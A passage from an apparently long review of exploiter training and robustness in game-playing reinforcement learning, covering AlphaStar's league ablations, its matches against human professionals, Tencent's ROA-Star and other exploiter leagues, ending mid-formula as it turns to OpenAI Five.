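Bertrand and colleagues found similar results for human players. They used 1.7 million tournament games between 20,000 StarCraft players and 4.7 million online games between more than 40,000 strong chess players. For chess, the largest component was fully transitive once they restricted the data to pairs who had met more than 80 times. The StarCraft result was less clear, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. They still conclude that both games are transitive, chess more so, although their introduction describes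 StarCraft II as highly non-transitive. Their data don't separate games by the race each player used, so some patterns that depend on race may have averaged out.

### What the exploiters added

To measure how much the exploiters helped, DeepMind trained leagues without them, a kind of test known as an ablation. The ablations used a much simpler setting than the main run, with only Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction. They also stopped after $10^{10}$ steps. At the speed that Vinyals and colleagues give, an agent in the main run would have processed about 19 times as many.

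| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On the Elo scale used here, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the built-in elite bot 603. Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so the gains of 153 and 131 points are well beyond sampling error, although a second training run might have produced different gains. On the usual chess scale, the total gain of 284 points would mean an 84% chance of beating the original agent. Vinyals and colleagues print a formula for their internal ratings that uses $e$ in place of 10, which would lower that chance to 67%.

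The improvement was measured against 57 agents: 17 validation agents, the first 20 Protoss main agents from the full league and its first 20 Protoss league exploiters. More than a third were exploiters, so an agent that had trained against exploiters had more relevant practice. This is a reasonable way to test whether training against some exploits helps against others, but the gain could be smaller against other kinds of opponents.

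Part of the gain may also come from extra computation. If the step limit applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters used several times as much computation as the league without them. DeepMind did not report a control that replaced the exploiters with more main agents. The ablation also does not show what league exploiters would contribute on their own, because their 131-point gain was measured by adding them to a league that already had main exploiters.

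Human data made a much larger difference in the same setting. An agent that learned without any human data reached 149 points, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Starting from the supervised agent raised this to 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the plans from human games raised it to 1,540, the starting point of the league ablation.

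Relative population performance, the measure in the last column, compares two whole populations. Each population chooses the best mixture of its members against the other, and the measure is the first population's expected score:

$$\text{RPP}(A, B) = p_A^{\top} P_{AB}\, p_B$$

Here $P_{AB}$ is the table of win rates between the members of $A$ and $B$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the equilibrium mixtures. Suppose population $A$ contains only rock and $B$ contains rock and paper. $B$ plays paper every time, and $A$ scores 0%. If $A$ gains a scissors player, its best mixture is two thirds rock and one third scissors, and its score rises to 33%, with ties counted as half a win.

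The rock player in this example has not improved. Similarly, some of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from the exploiters themselves, which the league can use in its mixture. Vinyals and colleagues call this a measure of exploitability, but it applies to the whole league. On the public ladder, AlphaStar played with a single main agent per race and could not switch to an exploiter when it faced an unfamiliar strategy. The Elo ratings are therefore better evidence that the exploiters improved the main agents.

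### Strong agents that forget

A second set of ablations kept only main agents and varied how the system chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues found the agent's lowest win rate against any past version at each point in training, then averaged those rates.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Win rate against the worst past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
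| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 Elo points of the mixture, a gap small enough that another training run might have reversed it. But on average, some past version of the self-play agent beat it more than half the time, so an opponent would not have needed a new strategy to beat it. The mixture won 71% of its games against its most difficult predecessor.

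The first two methods remembered how to beat their past opponents but learned much more slowly, and ended up hundreds of points lower. The mixture combined the speed of self-play with the memory of PFSP. Its 71% was measured only against opponents from its own past. The league ablation started from this same agent, and exploiters then added 284 points, which suggests that the agent had many weaknesses its predecessors had never found.

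### Seventeen held-out strategies

The league's internal results cannot show how the main agents would do against strategies no league member used. DeepMind therefore trained 17 validation agents without exploiters and kept them out of the league. Each had to follow one human strategy that the researchers had picked as interesting. One strategy was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base in the opening minutes. Another relied on early flying units.

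Each main agent played 160 games against each validation agent, and Vinyals and colleagues counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80. The share of beaten strategies rose steadily during training. The figure's caption wrongly describes the curve as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents. The axis label and the main text both support reading it as the share that the main agents beat.

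The validation result is better evidence of robustness than the exploiters' falling ratings, because the validation agents stayed the same while the main agents improved. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since a strategy counts as beaten even if it wins 49% of its games, which would be a strong result for a human against a Grandmaster-level agent. The main agents had also practised following plans from human games during training, so these kinds of strategy may not have been new to them. The validation agents were also not trained to find weaknesses in the finished main agents, as a new exploiter would have been.

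### Whether cycles shrink as skill rises

The spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues holds that strong play leaves less room for cycles. If so, later exploiters should find it harder to beat the main agents, whatever the details of their training. This would explain the main exploiters' decline if the evidence for the hypothesis from StarCraft were good enough.

The researchers used Nash clustering to measure cycles at different levels. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the players in a game, put every player in that mixture into the first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with those who remained. Every cluster contains one player in a game with a strict ranking, while all three strategies in rock-paper-scissors belong to a single cluster. Large clusters indicate many strategies that counter one another at about the same level.

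Eight of the nine games they tested were board games, several played on tiny boards, such as 3×3 Go. For each board game, they built about a thousand players from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. The clusters were largest in the middle and small at both ends. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used the AlphaStar league's payoff matrix and found a similar pattern of cluster sizes.

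Czarnecki and colleagues explain in an appendix that they did not choose the players in their StarCraft analysis, so the shape they found describes AlphaStar's league and not necessarily StarCraft itself. No AlphaStar agent ever tried to lose, so the shape should have been a cone, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top. The bottom was narrow because every later agent had trained to beat the earliest ones, which had never trained to defend themselves. Cycles began to appear when exploiters joined the league, so the widening in the middle is at least partly a product of DeepMind's training method.

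The narrow top may have a similarly mundane cause. The same paper describes an artificial game in which the score between two players is the difference in their skill plus a random term for that particular pairing:

$$f(i, j) = S_i - S_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} - W_{ji})$$

The skills $S$ and the random terms $W$ both follow a bell curve. The random terms are just as large for the best players as for average ones, but the game still has the shape of a spinning top because most players have middling skill. Many of them are close enough in skill for the random terms to create cycles, while there are too few players at the top. AlphaStar's league also had few independent players at the top, where recent snapshots of three main agents dominated. A hundred equally strong agents with different training might have formed many cycles.

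The theorem about enormously long cycles also leaves open whether strong players form cycles. Its proof constructs players that identify themselves to each other through harmless actions, such as tiny rotations of a unit, and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. At 60 actions per second, players can send 36,000 bits in ten minutes, which allows cycles of at least $2^{36{,}000}$ players. These players would be weak by any normal standard, and nobody would train one.

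Later analyses of the league offer mixed support for the hypothesis. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) finds mostly dominance between policies, with a significant cyclic part that is largest in the middle of training. This fits the hypothesis, but it comes from the same 888 snapshots and so has the same limitation. Omidshafiei and colleagues find a strong correlation in the league between an agent's strength and its number of cyclic relations, unlike in the board game Hex. A symmetrical spinning top, in which cycles rise and then fall with strength, would produce little correlation overall, so the league's shape was probably lopsided.

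Human games provide independent evidence, though not for StarCraft. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the spinning-top shape in every year of its data, with the most cycles among players rated between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) finds a similar shape in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These results make it more plausible that cycles become rarer among strong human players. They do not show how a strong player would fare against an opponent that had searched for that player's weaknesses over millions of games, as a later Go adversary did against KataGo, which it beats even though it loses to amateurs.

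Results from Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that a population from a single laboratory may not reveal a game's cycles. They found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo, whereas a broader sample of players for Go on a 3×3 board was strongly cyclic. The AlphaGo cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues reported in 2018 included Zen, which DeepMind did not build. AlphaStar's league was much more varied than those seven versions, but all its agents had the same network design, learned from the same human games and trained against one another.

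## Human players against AlphaStar, on stage and on the public ladder

Games against people are a more independent check on AlphaStar's strength than games within its own league. In December 2018 and January 2019, DeepMind arranged for two professionals to play early versions, and both knew they were facing an AI. In the second half of 2019, DeepMind tested later versions on Battle.net, the online service of StarCraft's maker, Blizzard, without opponents knowing they were playing an AI.

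### Ten wins in December 2018

TLO, the professional who worked with DeepMind, lost 5–0 to AlphaStar on December 12, 2018. He normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race the early AlphaStar could handle. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), he had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and considered himself below professional level with that race. His teammate Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist and a harder test, also lost 5–0 a week later. The rating site Aligulac then ranked MaNa 38th in the world and 12th among Protoss players, according to Vice's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive*. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on January 24, 2019.

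Both men faced a different agent in every game, and the agents played differently. Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), mentions one that built many Disruptors, a unit with a powerful area attack, and others that relied on Stalkers, which are mobile and can teleport short distances. A player who spotted a weakness in one agent might not find it in the next, so these series were a poor test of whether a human could learn to exploit AlphaStar.

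The December matches were also short. A player who wins 30% of games still loses five in a row about one time in six. MaNa's five straight losses therefore make AlphaStar the clear favourite under those conditions, but he might still have won a fair number of games in a longer series.

### MaNa's live win

MaNa played another game during the January broadcast, against a new agent that had to move a camera and received full details only of what was inside its frame. The December agents had received the details of every visible unit on the map at once, as if they were playing fully zoomed out. DeepMind had trained the new prototype for just seven days.

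AlphaStar was ahead at first and sent a large army towards MaNa's base. The Escapist column *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* describes what followed. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but were no serious threat. AlphaStar turned its entire army around to defend. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units out, and when it left, he brought them back. This happened repeatedly, and MaNa used the time to build an army of Immortals, heavy ground units that are normally effective against Stalkers. He then attacked and won.

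AlphaStar could have stopped the raids simply by leaving a few units at home, building defensive structures, or making one or two flying units to shoot down the transport. It could also have ignored the raids and attacked MaNa's base with its much larger army. Its parameters were fixed during the game, but Vinyals and Silver, who led the project, explained in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that the network had a memory of its own earlier actions and of where its camera had been. An agent with such a memory can respond differently to the fifth raid than to the first if it has learned to do so in training, so the columnist is only partly right to blame AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game. AlphaStar probably met few opponents in training that raided and withdrew in the same way.

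The raids' contribution to the win is less clear. Team Liquid's report credits MaNa's careful scouting and his Immortals. In the forum discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one user relays MaNa's comment that dropping Immortals into AlphaStar's base did not win him the game. The comment is second-hand, and the two explanations are compatible, since the raids gave him time to build the army.

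MaNa had lost with the same army in the fourth game of the December series, when he had about eight Immortals against a mass of Stalkers. AlphaStar split the Stalkers into groups, attacked from three sides at once, and teleported damaged ones out of range, and the Immortals died. One of the commentators, a strong Protoss player himself, said "that's not human." AlphaStar's Stalkers lost in the January game. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts watched the replays and thought that the camera agent was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations for the loss: trouble with the camera, too little training, and flaws that the December agents shared but that MaNa had not yet discovered. He favours the first two without ruling out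 the third.

His evidence on training is that the prototype had trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa. But training time is a rough guide here, because the prototype trained against an existing league and so had stronger opponents from the start than the agents that played TLO. DeepMind reported that it exceeded 7,000 rating points on an internal leaderboard, almost level with an otherwise similar agent without a camera. If that rating is right, the prototype was not a weak agent, and MaNa found a flaw that the agents in the league had not.

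A single win is weak evidence, and MaNa had already played five games against related AlphaStar agents. The agent's repeated mistake is more informative than the result. It marched its whole army home several times in one game, which suggests a stable flaw that a fixed policy would probably have shown again in a second game. But DeepMind did not report a rematch, a test of the same raids against the December agents, or a version retrained to stop the raids. The win therefore shows that one prototype had a serious weakness, but not how reliably MaNa could have exploited it.

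### Speed and fairness

According to Scientific American, critics also objected to the ten wins because they did not consider the matches a fair fight. Good control of units in combat can make up for a smaller army or a worse plan, and a computer can control units without a mouse. If AlphaStar won mainly by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any human can, its wins are weak evidence of good strategy.

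DeepMind had argued instead that AlphaStar won through better decisions, in both strategy and unit control, rather than through click rate, reaction time or its view of the map. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. The camera agent's high internal rating suggested that the wide view had not mattered much.

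This argument was weak on speed, because the comparison between the two agents changed only the interface and did not test how fast AlphaStar acted. The averages also did not show what the actions were for. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa compared these bursts in the second game against MaNa, where AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came to 495 APM and MaNa's to 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving any orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle. In 15 replays of games between professionals, Korzekwa found that peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, with no clear case above about 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar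 reached nearly 500 APM or more in combat, with no wasted clicks.

These figures depend on Korzekwa's judgement of when a player was mainly fighting, and he says he is not an expert on the game. His software also misplaced some events by a few seconds. Still, the difference is large, and together with the battle on three fronts it is good evidence that speed substantially influenced the December matches. This doesn't mean AlphaStar lacked strategic skill, since earlier StarCraft bots had acted far faster, at up to tens of thousands of actions per minute, without beating professionals.

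The critics also complained that AlphaStar made poor decisions and that its speed covered them up. Team Liquid's report lists attacks up well-defended ramps, Disruptors that damaged their own side, and more workers than its mineral fields could use efficiently. The extra workers may not have been a mistake. DeepMind describes building them as one of the strategies that survived in the league, and Vice notes that people began to ask whether human players had been wrong about the right number. A habit that looks strange to experts may be exploitable, but someone still has to show that it loses games.

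DeepMind's best reply was to tighten the rules for the final version. Camera movements counted towards its limit of 22 actions in five seconds, though one action could combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. On Battle.net, the Protoss agent averaged 205 APM and its human opponents 234. Its 99.9th percentile was 537, compared with 907 for the humans. Like the January averages, these peaks are a poor comparison because humans produce very high numbers by holding down a key. Korzekwa's study of ladder replays is more useful. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, he found peaks of at most 380 APM, all outside combat.

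An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues also suggests that the final system did not depend on acting at its maximum speed. In the simplified Protoss setting used for their other ablations, an agent trained with half the action limit reached an Elo rating of 1,536, against 1,540 with the full limit. Doubling or removing the limit lowered the rating by roughly 120 to 150 points. They attribute this to faster agents spending their training on perfecting small manoeuvres and learning fewer strategies. TLO gave Rock Paper Shotgun a similar account. He said that before the restrictions AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more varied soon after they were introduced.

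Some differences from human play remained. Vinyals told the same interviewer that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but the paper says the restriction applied only to certain actions, such as constructing buildings. The agent could select units anywhere on the map and target places off-screen more accurately than a human, though the paper adds that it did not seem to use these abilities. TLO judged the final conditions fair, but he also co-authored the paper. The reply answers most of the complaint about speed for the October 2019 version, but it does not justify DeepMind's original claim about the matches in December.

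### Ratings on Battle.net

From July 2019, players on the European server could agree to face AlphaStar in their normal ranked games, and most did. Vinyals and colleagues tested three snapshots for each race: one with supervised training only, one after 27 days in the league, and the final one after 44 days. The final agents played 30 games per race. Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, so AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven current maps it had trained on.

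For the final agents, the researchers did not use the rating that Battle.net displays. They spread the games over several accounts and calculated the rating that made the combined results most likely under Blizzard's own model:

$$P(\text{AlphaStar wins}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

Here $r$ is AlphaStar's rating, $r_i$ is the opponent's, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. To check the method, they applied it to TLO's latest 200 ladder games and got 6,334, almost exactly the 6,336 that Battle.net reported on average. This also allows a comparison between the final agents and a professional:

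| Agent | Rating | Predicted chance that a player rated 6,336 beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 81% |

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, which leaves roughly 180 people above it. Most professionals who beat the final version would therefore not have been underdogs. By these numbers, TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the early version while playing his second-best race, would have been the favourite against all three final agents.

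For thirty games against evenly matched opponents, the formula implies a margin of error of about 250 points in either direction. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg one, but the 213-point gap between Terran and Zerg could easily be due to chance. The paper does not print a win-loss record for any race. It shows the individual results as coloured curves, with the numbers in a data file, and the only perfect record it mentions is the Protoss agent's against Terran opponents.

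Vinyals and colleagues plotted win rates against the difference in rating. AlphaStar's results closely followed the model's predictions, as did those of human players above 6,000 points. The researchers found no sign that AlphaStar was unusually easy for weaker players to exploit, which might have led those players to beat it more often than predicted.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted AlphaStar's rating to the same games. If low-rated players had won too often overall, the rating would have come out lower. The plot can only show whether losses were distributed differently than predicted, such as too many to much weaker players and too few to stronger ones. The sample was also too small to show a modest effect. In 30 games against opponents rated 480 points lower, the model predicts six losses, but anywhere from two to ten would not be unusual.

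### One game at a time

Even a much larger sample of this kind could have missed a serious exploit. Suppose one opponent in a hundred uses a plan that beats AlphaStar nine times out of ten. In 90 games, the plan would appear about once, and the loss would look like any other. But if that player recognised AlphaStar and could play it again, the same plan would keep winning, and other players could copy it. In anonymous games, opponents have no reason to look for such a plan and usually get no second chance to use it. This is why Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play.

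Anonymity was hard to maintain. The researchers report that the midpoint agents played 60 games per race, and that they stopped the test while the ratings were still rising because anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. According to Korzekwa, players identified AlphaStar from replays because it never used control groups, the hotkeys almost all good players use to select their units. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator in the top 2%, beat one such opponent and realized only afterwards that it was probably AlphaStar. In the last minutes of the game, it had dropped workers from the air into his base to fight his army.

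Other players posted replays in which the suspected AlphaStar walled itself into its base, squeezed its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy, or stuck with a plan that was plainly failing. People can learn to provoke such mistakes, and sticking with a failing plan resembles what happened in MaNa's live game. But players tend to post their most unusual games. Korzekwa estimates that the likely AlphaStar accounts were at first winning 90–95% of their matches, so a few losses to players like Lowko were to be expected even without any exploit. The replays also date from before the final results, and further training may have removed some of these habits.

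The professionals who knew the final version best still saw weaknesses in it. TLO said in his statement for the paper that AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he did several things at once, and MaNa told DeepMind in October that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Both comments fit the live game, in which raids in one place stopped an attack in another. But the main agents had by then become steadily better against human strategies that DeepMind had excluded from their training. Deciding between these impressions would have required a long series in which players knew their opponent and could try the same plan again, as OpenAI allowed when it opened OpenAI Five to the public. Vinyals and colleagues report no such series for the final AlphaStar.

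## Later StarCraft II leagues with stronger exploiters

AlphaStar's league could correct only the weaknesses that its exploiters found, and they may have missed some. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues write that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in some of DeepMind's published replays with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They do not say which version of AlphaStar lost, and Grandmasters are strong players, so these losses only hint that the exploiters missed weaknesses.

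Researchers at Tencent, which also developed TStarBot-X, published a paper in 2023 on their own league, ROA-Star. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, they found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. In their view, an exploiter searching among all possible strategies is less likely to find a winning one as the main agent improves, so ROA-Star narrows the search.

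### Exploiters with a plan

AlphaStar's exploiters were unconditioned, meaning they had no plan to follow. Only its main agents received a plan from a human game and extra reward for following it. ROA-Star gives both to most of its exploiters, and each of these keeps its plan until its next reset.

Huang and colleagues grouped about 121,000 human games between Protoss players by the order in which the players built things, and chose 193 varied plans. The main agent practises these plans, and the system tracks how often it wins with each one and how far it departs from it. Without the second number, a good plan that the main agent never carries out properly would look like a bad plan. At each reset, the system chooses one of three kinds of exploiter:

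| Exploiter | Share of resets | Starting point | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often |
| Explorative | 50% | Supervised agent | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least closely |
| Unconditioned | 20% | As in AlphaStar | None |

An exploitative exploiter trains only on one good strategy, so it can learn to control that strategy's units better than a main agent that divides its training among many. An explorative exploiter trains on strategies that the main agent has little experience with.

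AlphaStar rewarded agents for following a plan, but an agent could collect most of that reward by building the common items and skipping the unusual ones that made the plan work. This made unusual plans hard to learn. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters earn reward only up to their first mistake, and an additional training signal pushes them towards the item they missed. In tests on six rarely used plans, an exploiter trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to build the last item of any plan. With the new method, the exploiter built the last item in 50–80% of the games in which it had completed all the earlier ones.

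Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the main agent, so they are a poor example of weaker agents beating stronger ones. A win could mean that a few hours of specialised practice made the copy slightly better than the original.

### Responding to the opponent during a game

An agent may know how to defend against a strategy but recognise it too late. For example, Protoss players can build Dark Templars, which are invisible to most units. An opponent who sees the building that produces them has time to prepare, but one who learns of them only when they attack may have no way to detect them.

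ROA-Star therefore adds an opponent model, a network that estimates what the other player is doing out of sight. The researchers trained it on human games. Its encoder summarises the enemy units, buildings and technologies that the agent has seen. Another part uses this summary to predict how many units and buildings of each type the opponent has, what it is researching and where its important buildings are. In the league, the encoder no longer changes, and every agent receives its summary as an extra input.

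The agents also earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction:

$$r_t = \max\big(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\, 0\big)$$

Here $H(t)$ is the prediction error at time $t$, measured as cross-entropy, and $t_{\min}$ is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. If the agent sends out a unit and finds a hidden building, the error falls and the agent receives the decrease as its reward. The agent receives no penalty when the error rises, because predictions become harder as the game goes on.

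Huang and colleagues tested two main agents, one with opponent modelling and one without, after five days of training. The agents played four specialists, each of which had practised a single plan without exploiters. Opponent modelling raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against a specialist that relied on Stalkers, and from about 50% to between 56% and 60% against the other three. The agent with opponent modelling also changed its first choice of technology depending on its opponent.

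The 22% result is a clear case of a narrow specialist beating an AlphaStar-style agent, though the specialist had not trained to exploit that agent. But the paper does not report how the specialist did against other opponents, so the specialist may not have been weaker overall.

### How often the new exploiters won

Huang and colleagues do not report how often either kind of exploiter beat the main agent it was training against, and show the results only as colours in a matrix of wins and losses. They interpret the matrix as showing that the old exploiters became less effective in the later days of training, whereas ROA-Star's main agent always had evenly matched opponents. An exploiter that is evenly matched with the main agent is useful for training but has not found a reliable way to beat it.

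The number of snapshots suggests that ROA-Star's exploiters rarely succeeded quickly. As in AlphaStar, the main exploiter saved a snapshot and reset when it passed the 70% test or reached a limit of $4 \times 10^8$ steps. The main agent completed $4.42 \times 10^{10}$ steps in 50 days. If the exploiters trained at the same speed, their step limits alone would have produced about 110 snapshots of the main exploiter and 221 of each league exploiter. The actual numbers were 113 for the main exploiter and 216 and 218 for the league exploiters. Successes before the limit must therefore have been rare, unless they came just before it.

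In a tournament among snapshots from the first ten days of both leagues, each pair played 100 games. ROA-Star's day-10 main agent won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its most difficult opponent, so no exploiter from either league, including the older ones, beat it in more than 56% of games. With roughly 300 opponents, sampling error could easily produce that 44% result even if the two agents were evenly matched.

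The day-10 main agent from the rebuilt AlphaStar league won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. That opponent may have been a much stronger ROA-Star main agent rather than an exploiter.

### What better exploiters added

To separate the effects of the changes, the researchers trained five Protoss-only leagues on one map, each for five days on the same hardware. Snapshots of the main agents then played 100 games per pairing, and the researchers recorded each final agent's lowest win rate against any other league's main agent.

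| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters following random plans | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both improvements | 50% |

Giving exploiters any plan helped, and choosing plans from the main agent's record helped more. However, the lowest win rate does not distinguish a particular weakness from general weakness, because an agent with no special flaw can still lose 94% of its games to a much better one. The opponents in this test were all main agents, so the 50% does not show that ROA-Star would have held up against a new exploiter.

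These results are better evidence about how AlphaStar's method works with little training than about AlphaStar itself. At ROA-Star's speed of about 11,000 steps per second, the ten-day replica's main agent had about 5% as much training as AlphaStar's. ROA-Star's exploiters had time limits one tenth as long as AlphaStar's, measured in steps. If the replica used the same limits, its unconditioned exploiters had much less time than AlphaStar's to catch up after each reset. The same problem had already caused Tencent's earlier copy of the league to fail. Starting exploiters from the main agent avoids this problem, but DeepMind's exploiters had ten times as many steps and may have had less need to start that way.

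The full ROA-Star run lasted 50 days and used 64 GPUs and 4,600 processor cores for each of its four agents. Huang and colleagues say it needed orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. It took about a quarter as many training steps per agent and about one-thirteenth as many for the whole league, partly because ROA-Star learned one race instead of three.

### Sixty games against professionals

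Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star played a long series against informed opponents. Three Protoss professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, then ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the final main agent. They played ten in one session and ten a week later, and could study replays during the breaks. The researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding the agent's weaknesses.

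ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. Those two had chosen to be paid more for a win than for a loss, while Cyan had chosen a flat fee, but a difference of two games is too small to attribute to the payment terms. ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

The agent won at least three of its first five games against each of the three professionals, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Jieshi and MacSed must each have won at least eight of their last fifteen games. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could beat the agent continually. The scores are consistent with this, but a player who discovered such a strategy in game 15 would have had only five games to use it. A 10–10 result is also compatible with a true win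 rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

The series is still much better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous games. But it does not show weaker players beating a stronger one, because ROA-Star had no ladder rating and its opponents were among the best in the world.

### Exploiters in two other leagues

TStarBot-X, Tencent's earlier system, helped exploiters keep up in another way. Han and colleagues let a new exploiter continue from an old one that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent. Some exploiters also began from supervised agents that specialised in one human strategy, such as attacking with workers. By the last day of the 57-day run, the league had 583 agents, and the main agent won more than half its games against all of them except a few of the most recent exploiters.

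This pattern fits exploiters that win until the main agent has trained against them. But the successful exploiters had often built on several periods of earlier training. Han and colleagues report that these exploiters' overall ratings caught up with the main agent's, so they were probably not much weaker than the agent they beat.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give a direct count of successes in a simpler setting, one-on-one sword fights in Ubisoft's game *For Honor*. Each exploiter started from random play and faced a frozen main agent. It counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels. The researchers' improved exploiter also used the main agent's own estimate of how well it was doing. While the duel continued, its reward was

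$$R'_t = R_t - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $Q$ is the main agent's estimate of its future reward from the next situation $s_{t+1}$ if it takes action $a$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The exploiter thus learned from each move that worried its opponent, not just from the final result.

With this method, the league produced 16 successful exploiters of frozen agents in 100 hours, compared with 13 with the ordinary reward. The improved league's main agent won 66–80% of its 1,000 duels against each of the main agents from three other leagues. A better supply of exploiters therefore coincided with a stronger main agent, although the comparison used only the best run of each league. Bairamian and colleagues do not report how the exploiters did against other opponents.

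### Exploiter training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have published little new evidence on this question from StarCraft II since ROA-Star. Some recent work on the game concerns language models. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) provides a platform where these models can play full games against one another, but it is not a league with exploiters. Work on other games offers more direct measurements.

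*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a test platform for fighting games that includes an AlphaStar-style league. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis on the same line of work, reports that a newly trained exploiter won about 94% of games against the league's frozen *Street Fighter* agent. League-trained agents were more robust than agents from some simpler methods, but the exploiter eventually beat the agents from every method tested. These agents learned without human games, so AlphaStar's agents may have been harder to exploit.

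Two smaller games give more encouraging results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, trained attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 against an early snapshot of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The attackers used small networks, so stronger attackers might have done better. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies agents that share a resource and must stop free-riders from taking too much. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced exploitability to 1.2–1.5, compared with 1.9–2.2 for training against one fixed adversary and 6 for an unprotected group.

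The clearest recent evidence of upsets comes from competitive Pokémon, in which two players command teams of creatures and choose their moves simultaneously. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters against their four top-rated agents. Each exploiter started as an agent trained only to imitate human players. In the simplest setting, where everyone used the same team, that agent had won 4 of 100 games against the top-rated one. After three million training steps, the exploiters won approximately 100% of their games against all four targets. The researchers did not test the exploiters against other opponents or retrain the losing agents.

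Their main tournament contains an upset that meets the first two conditions without any exploiter. An agent trained from scratch by fictitious play beat the top-rated agent 83–17 in the one-team setting, though neither had trained specifically to beat the other. It was weaker against the nine other agents, winning 72% of its games while the top-rated agent won 82%. The top-rated agent won some games against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships, but Angliss and colleagues report that strong human players could adapt and beat it after playing it enough times in a row.

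## OpenAI's Dota 2 training and its first defeats, 2017 and 2018

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 systems through self-play in games with randomised conditions, and did not train exploiters. People exposed most of the weaknesses OpenAI has described by playing against the systems. Its first bot, in 2017, played one-on-one and beat several of the world's best players, but visitors to a tournament soon found ways to defeat it. OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side game, lost to professional teams in August 2018.

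### One policy for five heroes

The five copies of OpenAI Five's network had the same parameters, but each had its own memory of the game and an extra input identifying the hero it controlled. A game took about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone would have given the network little guidance about any one of them. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded things that players generally consider good, such as earning gold and destroying towers. They subtracted the other team's average reward, so one team could gain only at the other's expense.

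A setting called team spirit controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. Hero $i$ received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

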